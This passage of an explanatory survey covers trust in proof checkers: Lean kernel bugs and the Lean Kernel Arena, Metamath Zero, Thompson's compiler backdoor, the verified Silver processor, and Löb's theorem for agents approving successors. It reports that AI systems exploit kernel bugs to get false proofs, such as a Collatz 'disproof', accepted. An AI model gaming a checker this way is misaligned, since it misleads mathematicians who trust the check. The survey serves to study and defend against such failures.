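According to the release notes, an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped most of the false proofs. It did not have the nested-type fault, it caught both exploits of the equality cache, and the counter overflow could not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime. Its one clear failure was the proposition fault. That is a good record for an unverified program, but de Moura commented on the bug report that such attacks are "going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. Paulson, whose prover Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, did not claim to be safe from them either in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his response to the Collatz affair.

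### The arena and other safeguards

The Lean Kernel Arena, which supplied the test results for Lean4Lean in the previous section, is meant to make such comparisons routine. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, maintains it, according to *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026). Anyone can submit a checker. Bugs that people find become tests, so new kernels are checked for mistakes already found in others.

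In late November 2026, the official Lean kernel was correct on all 247 Lean Kernel Arena tests that have a right answer. nanoda gave no wrong answers and declined two tests. It checked Mathlib in 16.0 minutes using four threads, less than half the time the official kernel took.

A further 30 tests have no agreed answer, and the official kernel and nanoda disagree on five of them. These disagreements show only that the two programs apply different rules. Deciding which one is right requires written rules, and the formal theory behind Lean4Lean does not yet specify data types. Verifying a kernel would force people to settle such cases, because they would have to state the rules before proving that the program follows them.

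The test built from the equality-cache bug also shows that a proof can be false even when several kernels accept it. Of the 18 entries listed for the test in the Lean Kernel Arena, 12 reject the false proof. Those that accept it include an old version of the official kernel and two other checkers, rpylean and nyaya. Several other entries, such as sokonanoda and still-nanoda, appear from their names to be variants of nanoda, and a variant adds less protection than a program written from scratch.

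Rechecking a proof with the same kernel adds almost no assurance. When an affected version of the official kernel rechecked the exported proof, it generated the same faulty recursor. The developers therefore changed the kernel, which used to install the recursors it generated without checking them. Since August it has type-checked each one and also checked that each computation rule returns a result of the type the recursor is declared to return. The second check is necessary because a faulty rule can be well typed and still return something of the wrong type.

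This resembles the proof-producing tools of earlier sections. A proposal in the Zulip Chat Archive would go further by moving the construction for nested types out of the kernel, leaving only code that checks the result. Joachim Breitner's new tool lean-inductive-models provides another separate check of data types, and it also caught both exploits of the equality cache.

The first fix for the proposition test was incomplete because another kernel file had its own copy of the old test, with a comment that the shared one should be used instead. Reading the code would have revealed the duplicate, as would verifying the kernel, since a proof has to cover every copy.

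### Proofs too long to read

Kernel bugs matter more when people don't read the proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO ran it through Lean's checker the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it. The article adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but the proposition fault shows that versions can share a bug. According to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma*, independent checkers also accepted the exported proof.

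De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had also checked OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with verifiers they built themselves. Mathematicians still dispute whether the theorem answers the original question, and checking the proof with more kernels cannot settle that.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that a Lean proof carries real information, but that if an AI system wrote it, one should run certain tests before relying on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, and by 12 November nobody had run those tests on them systematically. Three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted by then because of a sign error.

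### Which bugs a verified kernel would have excluded

The table sorts the main Lean faults of 2026 by where they occurred. "Proof about the kernel" means a complete proof, such as the one Carneiro is working towards, that the kernel's functions accept only what the rules allow.

| Fault | Where it lay | Would a proof about the kernel exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in definitions | adding a definition to the environment | yes |
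| Unchecked parameters of nested types | data types | yes |
| Recursor and computation rule that disagree | data types, through the equality cache | yes, but a proof about the equality test alone would not |
| Wrong answer on whether a type is a proposition | access to record fields | yes |
| Overflow of the reference counter | Lean's runtime | no |
| Wrong results for large numbers | GMP | no |
| String function that disagrees with its definition | compiled library code | no |

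De Moura says that finishing Lean4Lean's verification would have exposed the nested-type fault. It would probably have exposed the other faults in the first four rows too. But as of the published version, Carneiro's proofs did not cover data types, access to record fields or the function that adds definitions to the environment, which is where the four faults were. Rocq's guard check and evaluators follow the same pattern. This is probably because complicated features are hard to implement correctly and hard to verify, so developers verify them last.

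The equality cache shows that a theorem can seem sufficient and still miss a bug. The faulty cache met Carneiro's specification for the equality test, because equality in the rules is transitive and so grouping equal terms adds only true equations. The problem came from code that relied on the test giving the same answer when repeated, and only a proof about that code would have revealed it.

To rule out the bugs in the last three rows, a theorem must cover lower-level code. Lean4Lean runs on Lean's runtime, so even with a complete proof about its functions, users would still have to trust the reference counter. Candle's theorem is about machine code, including the memory management and arithmetic that the CakeML compiler builds into the program, so a fault in either would contradict the theorem. The string function can do harm only if a user chooses to trust compiled code, and a checker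 can refuse proofs that rely on compiled code, as Lean4Lean does with `reduceBool`.

The kernel faults that Selsam reported are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith, because each needs a specially constructed input. But an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may construct such an input, as the Collatz "disproof" suggests. If a prover is used to verify its own kernel and such a system wrote most of the correctness proof, at least one of the programs that recheck the proof should share no code with that kernel.

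## Metamath Zero: a small checker meant to verify its own binary

Before Lean4Lean, Mario Carneiro started Metamath Zero, a proof checker meant to be small enough for one person to read. He also wants it to check a formal proof that its own executable is correct. That proof would cover every instruction in the executable, so it would rule out faults like those in Lean's runtime and in GMP. Carneiro has written the theorem and all the definitions needed to state it, but as of July 2026 he had not finished the proof.

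In a talk about the project, *x86 verification from scratch*, Carneiro (2019) argued that any serious verification tool should be able to prove itself correct. He also advised against formalising anything that was not designed with formalisation in mind, such as C, ML, HOL Light, HOL4, Coq and Lean. In his 2022 dissertation, he explains why he did not start from an existing prover. He considers the kernels of Coq, Lean and Isabelle too complicated. CakeML shows that HOL4's approach can work, but the bootstrap is very resource-intensive. Metamath, which Norman Megill developed in 1990, has a very simple checker but no support for verifying programs. Carneiro kept Metamath's approach to checking and built the rest around it.

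### A logic without built-in axioms

A Metamath Zero user first declares sorts, such as `wff` for formulas and `nat` for numbers, then symbols such as → that combine expressions, and then axioms. The result is a many-sorted first-order logic. Implication and the quantifiers are ordinary declared symbols, and the checker has no special knowledge of them. It allows a proof to do three things:

- cite a hypothesis of the theorem;
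- replace a defined symbol with its definition, or the reverse;
- apply an axiom or earlier theorem, with expressions in place of its variables.

Modus ponens, for example, is an axiom with the premises φ → ψ and φ and the conclusion ψ. To use it with 0 < x for φ and 1 < x for ψ, a proof must already contain 0 < x → 1 < x and 0 < x. The checker then accepts 1 < x.

Substitution can make an axiom false when quantifiers are involved. The axiom φ → ∀x φ holds only if φ does not contain x, since substituting x = 0 for φ would otherwise give x = 0 → ∀x x = 0. HOL Light renames bound variables to avoid such clashes, but Metamath Zero never does. Each axiom declares which names its variables may contain, and the checker rejects any substitution that breaks the declaration. It also rejects harmless substitutions in which x occurs only as a bound variable, but Carneiro notes that this does not reduce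 what one can prove.

Metamath Zero also closes two gaps in Metamath. Metamath represents formulas as strings of symbols, so if a user's notation is ambiguous, a proof can exploit the two readings of one string to derive a contradiction. Metamath Zero avoids this by representing formulas as trees. Metamath also treats definitions as axioms, and only one of its 17 known checkers tests whether they are harmless. The Metamath Zero checker verifies definitions itself.

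### Two files

The checker takes two files as input. The specification is a text file (`.mm0`) for people to read. It contains the sorts, symbols, axioms, definitions and theorem statements, but no proofs. The proofs are in a binary file (`.mmb`), which nobody needs to read. The proof file may introduce its own definitions and lemmas, but no new axioms, sorts or undefined symbols.

Carneiro gives the example of a competition to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The organisers write the statement as a specification and accept proof files from anyone, including dishonest entrants and machine-learning systems that submit gigabytes of proof. The specification has to define the natural numbers and exponentiation, but not modular forms, although the known proof depends on them. Removing the theorems from set.mm, Metamath's main ZFC-based library, and keeping the definitions would cut its formal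 text by more than 99 per cent.

People write the proofs in a third language, Metamath One, which has tactics and an editor interface. Its compiler translates them to the binary format, and a bug in the compiler can only produce a file that the checker rejects.

### Why checking takes almost linear time

The proof file is a list of instructions for a simple machine with a stack, and the checker reads it once from start to finish. To prove b → a from the hypothesis a, the instructions do the following:

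1. Put a on the stack and record it as a hypothesis.
2. Build the expression b → a and save it under a number.
3. Build a → (b → a), using the saved expression, and apply the axiom φ → (ψ → φ) to prove it.
4. Apply modus ponens, with the saved b → a as the claimed conclusion.

The checker never searches, because each instruction names the theorem it uses, the expressions to substitute and the result. The checker only compares the result with the theorem's statement. Comparisons are fast because the file must build each expression only once and then refer back to it. Two expressions are equal exactly when they have the same memory address, so the checker compares addresses instead of trees.

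Checking can still take more than linear time, because each use of a theorem requires a pass over its statement. In the worst case, the time is proportional to the length of the proof times the length of the longest statement, but this happens only in contrived files that repeatedly apply a theorem with a very long statement.

Carneiro translated set.mm, which contains over 34,000 proofs, into this format. In 2019, he reported that his checker, a C program called mm0-c, verified them in 195 milliseconds on one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel processor, using under a megabyte of working memory. The fastest checker for the original Metamath format took 927 milliseconds on an equally fast processor. He calls the comparison unfair because his translation adds information and rearranges the file to make checking faster. No newer measurement seems to exist, and *Carnap Ten Years Later* (Leach-Krouse,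 2026) still cites under 200 milliseconds as the record.

In exchange for this speed, Metamath Zero needs every step of a calculation in the proof file, whereas Rocq's kernel can evaluate a long calculation itself, so the proof stays short. Carneiro's compiler relies on such step-by-step proofs, and he shows that their length can stay proportional to the length of the calculation. For instance, two lemmas are enough to add numbers in unary notation: a + 0 = a, and if a + b = c, then a + S b = S c. The proof uses one of them for each step of the addition.

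### What it takes to state the theorem

A theorem about an executable file requires a base theory and definitions of the processor, the file format and the checker's own language. Carneiro has written each as a Metamath Zero specification with a proof file.

The base theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Files, programs and proofs are finite objects, so numbers can encode them. Carneiro's library, which had 2,687 theorems in 2022, builds from addition up to pairs, finite sets, recursion and lists. It treats a number as a finite set by reading its binary digits, as Kumar and colleagues did in HOL4. Carneiro added sorts and axioms for character strings because encoding strings as numbers would have made proofs about long files clumsy. These axioms appear to add no new theorems about numbers, but a reader has to accept them along with Peano's.

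The processor definition has one relation that decodes bytes into an instruction and another that describes what the instruction does. It covers about 89 instructions, while the full x86 architecture has 1,503 by Carneiro's rough count. The omissions are safe because a program that reaches an unknown instruction gets stuck in the model, and the theorem requires that the checker never get stuck. A missing instruction can therefore make the theorem unprovable but not false.

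The model of the operating system is even simpler. A program can read input, write output, open files and exit. When it reads any file other than its standard input, the result may be any sequence of bytes. Linux executables use the ELF format, and Carneiro defined only the simplest kind of ELF file and how the system loads it into memory.

The predicate Valid defines the checker's language on the bytes of a specification. A text s is Valid if it parses as a specification and one can add definitions and proofs that derive all its theorems from its axioms. This definition does not mention the proof-file format, so Carneiro can change the format without changing the theorem about the checker.

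### The theorem in words

The 2019 specification has two theorems about a program V, the checker's executable:

- If the operating system has loaded V and is about to start it, then on every input V terminates without printing anything.
- If V then reads a text s and exits with code 0, the signal for success, s is Valid.

Because the model lets the proof file contain anything, the second theorem covers every possible proof file, including malicious ones.

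A program that always reports failure would satisfy both theorems. So, as with Jitawa, someone has to run the checker on real proofs and see it succeed. One of those runs would be on the specification of the theorem itself. The specification also declares V without giving its bytes, which means only that some program with these properties exists, and the proof file supplies the bytes. A reader therefore has to check that the program in the proof is the one on her computer, because otherwise the proof might be about a program that always fails.

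### Why Gödel's theorem does not apply

The second theorem establishes that the theorems in s have proofs, not that they are true. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, it has the form "if V accepts φ, then □φ", where □φ means that φ is provable from the axioms in s. Such statements can be proved in Peano arithmetic by tracing how the program handles each instruction in the proof file.

Suppose s contains Peano's axioms and the theorem 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove "if V accepts s, then Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1". But it cannot prove that V never accepts s, because this would amount to proving its own consistency, at least if V accepts some proof file for every provable specification. Carneiro considers this limitation technical, though he notes that people often cite Gödel's theorem to argue that a self-verifying checker is pointless. He expects a suitably modified statement to be "morally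 equivalent" to a proof of the system by itself.

Anyone who relies on the theorem still has to trust that Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent, as with Milawa's logic. They also have to judge whether the axioms in s are true, because a specification can use ZFC or any other theory, and the theorem about V does not establish that the theory is sound.

### A compiler that writes proofs

The remaining task is to prove the theorem for an actual program. Proving it directly for thousands of bytes of machine code would be tedious, so Carneiro designed a programming language, Metamath C, and a compiler that outputs an executable together with a proof about it. CakeML's developers instead proved their compiler correct once, for all programs. Because Carneiro's compiler produces a proof for each program, bugs in it do not threaten soundness. He can also use unverified software for difficult choices,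 such as which value to keep in which register, because checking an allocation is easier than verifying the allocator.

Types in Metamath C can express facts about values. A function can require, as an extra argument, a proof that x + y is less than 2³², and the compiler can then rely on the sum fitting in 32 bits. These proof arguments do not appear in the machine code. A programmer without a proof can insert a test that stops the program when the condition fails, and the theorem allows the program to stop this way.

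The compiler works in five stages:

1. It checks the program's types, including the embedded proofs.
2. It breaks the program into basic blocks, which are sequences of operations without jumps into the middle, and keeps the types.
3. It translates the blocks to x86 instructions, assigns registers and writes the bytes of the executable.
4. It proves that the bytes decode to those instructions. For example, the byte c3 decodes to the instruction that returns from a function.
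5. It proves that the instructions of each function do what the function's type promises.

The final theorem is that the executable never gets stuck, can always reach an exit, and has the specified property if it exits with code 0. This guarantees termination only if the program is deterministic, since a program that can either loop or stop at each step could loop forever. Carneiro thinks a stronger version is possible.

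### What exists and what is missing

When Carneiro submitted the dissertation in 2022, the compiler carried out the first four stages, but the fifth was incomplete. In the project's README as of July 2026, Carneiro still wrote that the proof of the main theorem would exist "eventually".

| Link | State |
|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic and its library | finished |
| definition of x86 and the executable format | finished for the instructions the compiler needs |
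| definition of the checker's language | finished |
| statement of the main theorem | finished |
| working checker in C | finished, but unverified |
| checker rewritten in Metamath C, with its proof | explorations in 2022 |
| compiler: machine code and proof of decoding | working in 2022 |
| compiler: proof that the code meets its specification | incomplete in 2022 |
| proof of the main theorem | missing in July 2026 |

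The README may be behind the code, especially in the two compiler rows. The dissertation is the latest detailed account of those. For the older Metamath language, *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) reports a "plausibly correct" checker in Lean that completes an earlier project of Carneiro's.

People already use Metamath Zero without the theorem. Leach-Krouse wrote a second checker, mm0-zig, for the next version of Carnap, a website that more than 45,000 students have used to learn logic. He chose the format more because the checker is "small enough to fit in one person's head" than for its speed. The README lists more checkers by other people, some of them unfinished.

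### How much a reader has to inspect

Carneiro's remedy for the circularity of self-verification is to leave people little to read. The table compares the sizes given for several systems.

| System | What a reader inspects | Size | Further software to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | source code of the kernel | 544 lines | OCaml |
| Milawa | source code of the kernel | about 2,000 lines | a Lisp system, or HOL4 if the reader relies on the proof about Jitawa |
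| Rocq | source code of the kernel | about 30,000 lines | OCaml and C compilers |
| MetaRocq | typing rules | about 1,000 lines | Rocq's kernel, which checked the proofs, and OCaml |
| Metamath Zero, if finished | specification, and the checker's binary | a few thousand lines for the specification | the operating system |

The figure for Metamath Zero is Carneiro's estimate of the length of a specification with all its axioms and definitions in extreme cases. It is larger than HOL Light's 544 lines, but it would include the processor and the file format, whereas HOL Light's figure leaves out the whole OCaml system. All the systems in the table also depend on the processor.

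Checking time also matters, because each reader should be able to repeat the check. In 2019, Carneiro put the time for the proof of CakeML's compiler at about 14 hours. He expected his own toolchain to be at least a thousand times faster, but said his estimate for the x86 part was little more than a guess. Nobody can test that estimate until the fifth stage of his compiler works.

Using Peano arithmetic also offers a way around the circularity of a checker that verifies itself. Almost every prover can express Peano arithmetic, and Carneiro has already built translations from Metamath Zero to HOL systems and Lean. He used the Lean translation to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, taking most of the proof from set.mm. Once the correctness proof exists, someone could translate it and have a prover with an unrelated kernel check it.

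## From the prover's machine code to the processor

Candle's theorem and the one Carneiro plans for Metamath Zero are both about a list of bytes and a mathematical model of an x86 processor. To believe that a real computer will behave accordingly, one also has to trust four things below the bytes:

- the instruction-set model, which defines what each machine instruction does;
- the processor's design, which engineers write in a hardware description language such as Verilog;
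- synthesis, the translation of that design into a circuit;
- the physical chip.

Most makers of consumer processors keep their designs private, so researchers who wanted to extend their proofs to the hardware have had to build their own processors. One can also doubt the machine code itself, because some program had to produce it.

### Compilers that reinsert their own faults

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem with the bytes in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the next. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

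1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds a back door to it.
2. Make another change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source and adds both changes to the result.
3. Compile this source, install the binary, and restore the original source.

The source is now clean, but the installed binary puts both changes back every time it compiles the compiler, so reading the source does not reveal them. An infected ML compiler could similarly recognise a prover's kernel and add a case that accepts 0 = 1.

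Bootstrapping CakeML inside HOL4 counters this attack. No existing compiler translates the source, and the correctness theorem covers the resulting bytes, so a back door that changed the program's output would contradict the theorem.

HOL4 still runs on an unverified ML system. To corrupt the output, an infected ML system would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem, or alter the bytes when HOL4 writes them to a file after the proof. Both are harder than recognising a login program. Repeating the process on an unrelated ML system and comparing the files would probably reveal either attack.

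CakeML is a large development, but *A minimalistic verified bootstrapped compiler (proof pearl)* (Myreen, 2021) shows that the method also works on a small scale. Myreen develops a verified compiler inside a prover and bootstraps it there, aiming for clarity and minimalism. The small size makes the argument easier to follow and repeat, but it does not reduce what must be trusted, because a verified compiler of any size is only an intermediate step in the proof. The work covers only a compiler, so it does not show how small a stack that includes the processor could be.

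Thompson added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode. On an x86 machine, CakeML programs depend on a loader and on microcode.

### The Silver processor

To remove such dependencies, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, designed a processor called Silver, verified it in HOL4 and ran CakeML programs on it. They call the result a verified stack, a computer system whose proof covers every layer from the application to the hardware design.

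Silver's instruction set is small. Each instruction is 32 bits long and operates on 32-bit words. The set includes instructions for loading constants, arithmetic and logic, shifts, memory access and jumps, as well as Interrupt, which notifies outside hardware, for example that there is text to print. In HOL4, the instruction set is a function, Next, that maps the machine's state (memory, registers, program counter and a record of outputs) to its state after one instruction.

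The processor is a different HOL4 function, which gives the state of the circuit after n clock cycles. Lööw derived it from Next by hand, in steps. Two differences took most of the thought:

- *Waiting.* Next reads memory instantly, but a real processor sends a request and waits. One instruction therefore takes several clock cycles.
- *Sharing.* In Next, the definition of almost every instruction includes a calculation of the next instruction's address. Translating this literally would build a separate circuit for each instruction, so the processor has one circuit that they all use.

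Silver executes one instruction at a time and in order, without the overlapping execution (pipelining) that makes commercial processors fast.

The theorem connecting the two functions is that for every number of instructions n, there is a number of clock cycles m after which the processor's memory and registers match those after n steps of Next. The theorem does not cover other clock cycles, so Lööw and colleagues needed a separate lemma that nothing visible changes in any clock cycle after a program has halted.

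### Generating the Verilog

Synthesis tools cannot read HOL4 functions, so a proof-producing tool translates the processor function into Verilog. The tool follows the design of Myreen and Owens's translator for CakeML. Lööw and Myreen's *A Proof-Producing Translator for Verilog Development in HOL* describes the tool in more detail.

The 2019 paper illustrates the tool with a circuit of two processes that run in every clock cycle. Process A adds 1 to `count` if a signal called `pulse` is on. Process B sets `done` to true if `count` is above 10. In HOL4, both are functions that read the state as it was at the start of the cycle. The generated Verilog for A is

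`if (pulse) count <= count + 8'd1;`

where `<=` postpones the write until the end of the cycle. If the write took effect immediately, then in a cycle where `count` goes from 10 to 11, the value of `done` would depend on which process ran first. The tool accepts only designs in which postponed writes are enough to keep the processes from interfering.

Along with the Verilog program, the tool produces a theorem that the program and the HOL4 function behave the same. The theorem relies on Lööw and Myreen's HOL4 definition of what programs mean in a small part of Verilog. Properties proved of the function therefore also hold for the Verilog program. For example, if one proves in HOL4 that the function's `done` eventually becomes true if pulses keep arriving, the same follows for the Verilog program.

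### One theorem for the whole stack

Lööw and colleagues use a word-counting program to explain how the layers fit together. The table lists them from the top down.

| Layer | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|
| CakeML program | it terminates and prints the number of words |
| Machine code | it behaves like the CakeML program or stops early for lack of memory, provided that system calls work as CakeML assumes |
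| System calls | short pieces of Silver machine code for reading input, writing output and so on do what CakeML assumes |
| Processor function | some number of clock cycles reproduces any given number of instructions |
| Verilog | it behaves like the processor function |

The layers compose because neighbouring theorems use the same definitions. The machine-code theorem is about repeated steps of Next, and the processor theorem replaces those steps with clock cycles. The theorem about system calls proves most of what the machine-code theorem had only assumed about its surroundings. There is no operating system, so the system-call code sits in memory next to the program. The combined theorem, in words, is:

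The Verilog processor eventually halts and stays halted if the input is at most about 5 MB, the memory initially holds the program, the system-call code and the input, and the devices around the processor behave as modelled. By then it has printed the correct output, or only the beginning of it if the exit code signals failure.

For Milawa on Jitawa and for Candle, the reader has to trust the model of the processor's instructions. Here that model, Next, only links the proofs about the compiler and the processor, and it does not occur in this statement. If Next described an instruction wrongly, the proofs would go through only if the compiler and the processor both conformed to the wrong description, and the combined theorem would still hold.

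Extending the proof to the processor also exposed a fault in CakeML's main compiler theorem, described above. Its assumptions included an inconsistent condition on pointer alignment, and a theorem with contradictory assumptions guarantees nothing about any real run. Nobody noticed until Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver meets the assumptions. The mistake was easy to fix, but it shows that assumptions can look reasonable to experts and still be impossible to satisfy.

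### What ran on the board

The team put Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be configured after manufacture. They used it to run programs for word counting and sorting, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines takes a few seconds. Compiling a one-line program takes about four hours, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times as long as the two to three seconds it takes on a modern Intel processor.

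The first programs stopped immediately because the memory layout and the start-up code were slightly wrong. This did not contradict the theorem, which allowed a program to give up as if it had run out of memory. The team then changed the start-up code so that it no longer does this. Lööw (2021) recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, that a "hello world" program also revealed small problems in the unverified Python scripts around the processor. The known failures were all in places where the theorem gave no guarantee. The next program he ran was the whole compiler. He left it running overnight, expecting to find the processor in some inexplicable error state, but the output matched the reference machine code exactly.

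The proof checker reads proofs in OpenTheory, a format for exchanging proofs between HOL provers. It appears to be Abrahamsson's checker, which uses the same kernel as Candle. So a verified HOL kernel has run on a verified processor, but only to check finished proofs that fit into 5 MB of input. The team does not report how long the checking took.

Candle itself does not seem to have run on Silver. CakeML's publication list, which extends into 2026, has no paper about such a run. Candle needs input during a session, whereas Silver's input has to be in memory before the program starts. Silver would also be too slow for practical use, since at the ratio above it would need three to five days for what Candle does in one minute on an Intel processor.

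Lööw reports that Erbsen and colleagues, who built a later stack, objected that earlier projects had made the task easier by restricting interaction, inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. He replies that Silver could just as well have used an established instruction set such as RISC-V, and that he sees no obstacle to interactive input. He concedes that loading the input in advance may not have reduced what one has to trust, because it moves the complexity into the Python script. But he thinks one should judge a stack by what its developers did, not by what they could have done.

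It is debatable how much a prover gains from verified hardware. Lööw notes that the processor problems that recently made headlines were security leaks such as Meltdown and Spectre, whereas Intel's division bug of 1994 produced wrong results. A leak does not make a checker accept a false proof. Running the check on several different processors, as Davis did with Milawa, protects against wrong results and takes much less work than verifying a processor, but it does not yield a correctness theorem.

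### Below the Verilog

The formal chain for Silver ends at a Verilog program represented as data in HOL4. Unverified software prints it as text, and Vivado, a commercial program from the FPGA's manufacturer, turns the text into a configuration for the chip. The board's memory, some handwritten Verilog that connects Silver to it, and a second processor that runs Linux and the Python scripts also have to work. Since nobody has verified Vivado, Thompson's attack is possible here too. A synthesis tool could recognise a particular processor and change it.

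The HOL4 definition of Verilog also has to agree with how Vivado interprets the language. The official standard cannot settle whether it does. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (Lööw, 2025) shows that the standard is inconsistent with practice and with itself, even for the part of Verilog that describes hardware. Silver avoids most features of the language. All its processes share one clock, and the generated code postpones writes to shared variables. Lööw and colleagues consider the meaning of this subset uncontroversial, which is plausible but has not been proved.

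Lööw's *Lutsig* describes a verified compiler from Verilog to netlists, which list a circuit's basic components and the connections between them. The compiler would extend the chain of proof down to the netlist, making the definition of Verilog another link in the middle. As of 2021, however, Lutsig could not handle Silver. Even for the designs it can handle, other tools still place the components on the chip, route the wires and encode the configuration. According to Lööw's undated slides, *The current state of Verilog semantics modelling in HOL4*, Ning Dong added pipelining to Silver in 2023, and a verified tool for comparing Verilog designs was in progress.

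An older project, the CLI stack, had already produced a manufactured chip. Around 1990, the project described a processor called FM9001 in a hardware language made for the purpose and verified it in Nqthm. LSI Logic manufactured the processor, and it passed every test. One test ran a Nim-playing program that the project had proved to win whenever possible. But the project's compilers were for very simple languages and could not be run on the processor itself.

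### From Lean to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a chain that starts in Lean 4 and ends with a chip design submitted for manufacture. Over five weeks, Hickey directed AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote a small compiler, a program that switches between tasks, a RISC-V processor and the Lean proofs. He reviewed none of the proofs. All the figures are self-reported.

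Different programs check different steps:

- Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files that Lean generates.
- SAT-based equivalence checks compare those files with the Verilog that the manufacturing tools read.
- Further checks of this type compare that Verilog with the netlist that synthesis produces.

A tool can compare two circuits by giving them the same inputs and state and adding a component that outputs 1 if their results differ. It translates the combined circuit into a logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a case where the output is 1. If there is none, the circuits agree. One has to trust both the solver and the program that translates the Verilog into the formula. The CakeML project has published a verified checker for the proofs that SAT solvers can output. Using it could remove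 the need to trust the solver, but not the translation program.

Hickey explains that Lean's kernel could not check these steps because no general tool for importing Verilog into Lean existed in August 2026. Lööw and colleagues had considered ordinary equivalence checkers for the step below Silver's Verilog, but pointed out that these do not produce proofs that could be combined with the theorem in HOL4. Hickey therefore states his verification link by link and gives no single theorem for the whole chain.

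In addition, Lean generated only part of the design. In the version submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from Lean, and AI agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. According to Hickey's breakdown of the revised design, Lean generated the units that multiply and add numbers and the circuits that feed them data, but not the RISC-V core. Silver's theorem covers the entire processor but ends at the Verilog, whereas Hickey's checks reach the netlist but Lean proofs cover less than a third of the flip-flops.

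Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but his claim that the kernel makes such an error "structurally impossible" is too strong. The agents wrote the proofs in July and August 2026, when other people were finding ways to prove False in Lean's official kernel. His audit of the axioms behind each theorem would not reveal a proof that exploited a kernel bug, though nothing suggests that the agents produced one. Rechecking the proofs with current versions of several independent kernels would be a better safeguard.

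Unverified tools turn the netlist into a chip layout, and a factory then has to make the chip. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs together. The service estimated delivery for 12 May 2027.

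## How each system deals with Löb's theorem

Some theorems about provers conclude that whatever the prover accepts is provable in its logic, and others conclude that it is true. Löb's theorem restricts only conclusions about truth, because a theory cannot prove in general that its own proofs lead to true statements. Extending a correctness proof from a prover's source code to its machine code or processor changes what the correctness theorem is about, but not the form of its conclusion.

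| Case | What the proof covers | Theory of the proof | Extra assumption | Conclusion | Left on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa's levels | the checkers of Levels 2 to 11 | Milawa's own logic | none | Level 1 can prove whatever the new checker accepts | Level 1 and the Lisp system |
| Milawa on Jitawa | logic, kernel and machine code | HOL, in HOL4 | none, since HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic | every theorem it prints is valid | HOL4, the processor and its model |
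| Inner HOL | rules and definitions of HOL | HOL, in HOL4 | a universe of sets, with an infinite set for consistency | every derivable sequent is valid, and HOL is consistent | HOL4 and the definitions |
| Reflection tool | one formula φ at a time | HOL, in HOL4 | a strongly inaccessible type | if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ | HOL4 |
| Model polymorphism | a safety predicate for replaceable programs | HOL, in HOL4 | t + 1 nested levels where the inner proof assumes t | if inner HOL proves that t levels imply safety for t updates, the program is safe for t updates | HOL4, each version's proof checker, the definition of safety |
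| Candle | a HOL kernel, down to machine code | HOL, in HOL4 | none | inner HOL derives every theorem on the private channel | HOL4, the processor and its model, C code for input and output |
| MetaRocq | a type checker for most of Rocq | Rocq | normalisation and some properties of the guard check | the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | Rocq's kernel, the typing rules, OCaml |
| Lean4Lean (unfinished) | a type checker for Lean | Lean | n inaccessible cardinals for every n | the checker never accepts a proof of False | Lean's kernel and compiler |
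| Metamath Zero (unfinished) | the checker's executable | Peano arithmetic | none | every specification it accepts has proofs | the processor, the operating system, the axioms in the specification |

Every conclusion in the table about truth depends on an extra assumption or on a theory stronger than the logic under study. The conclusions about provability need neither, except in MetaRocq, where the proof that the checker terminates already requires normalisation.

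### Approving a successor of equal strength

An agent that inspects the code of a proof-based successor learns □φ, where φ is a statement such as "this action is safe", but it needs φ itself. The projects in the table suggest five ways to deal with this gap when the agent and its successor use the same theory T.

Milawa leaves the gap open in its logic and relies on the kernel's `switch` command to turn a faithful checker's verdicts into theorems. An agent that followed the same rule could immediately approve an exact copy of itself, and any number of further successors of equal strength, without a new axiom, but its designer would have to justify the rule from outside the logic. Fallenstein and Soares's agent compares building a successor with its other possible actions. An agent with Milawa's rule cannot make that comparison, because it cannot derive that the successor's actions will be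 good. The rule also covers only the proof checker, so a successor with a new default policy needs a separate argument.

The alternative rule that Fallenstein and Kumar suggested, which requires truth instead of provability at Level 1, would admit different successors. If the new checker has the consistency of the old logic as an extra axiom, Milawa's rule excludes it, because the old logic does not prove that axiom. The truth rule could admit it, given a large enough universe of sets. Milawa's rule admits an exact copy, but the truth rule would exclude it unless the agent has an assumption that the copy lacks, in which case the agent and the copy are not equally strong.

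The HOL projects deal with Löb's theorem by proving soundness in a stronger theory. An agent that assumes a strongly inaccessible type can use this method to justify trusting a successor that uses plain HOL, but not one as strong as itself. Candle's users also have to rely on a stronger theory to conclude that its theorems are true and not merely derivable.

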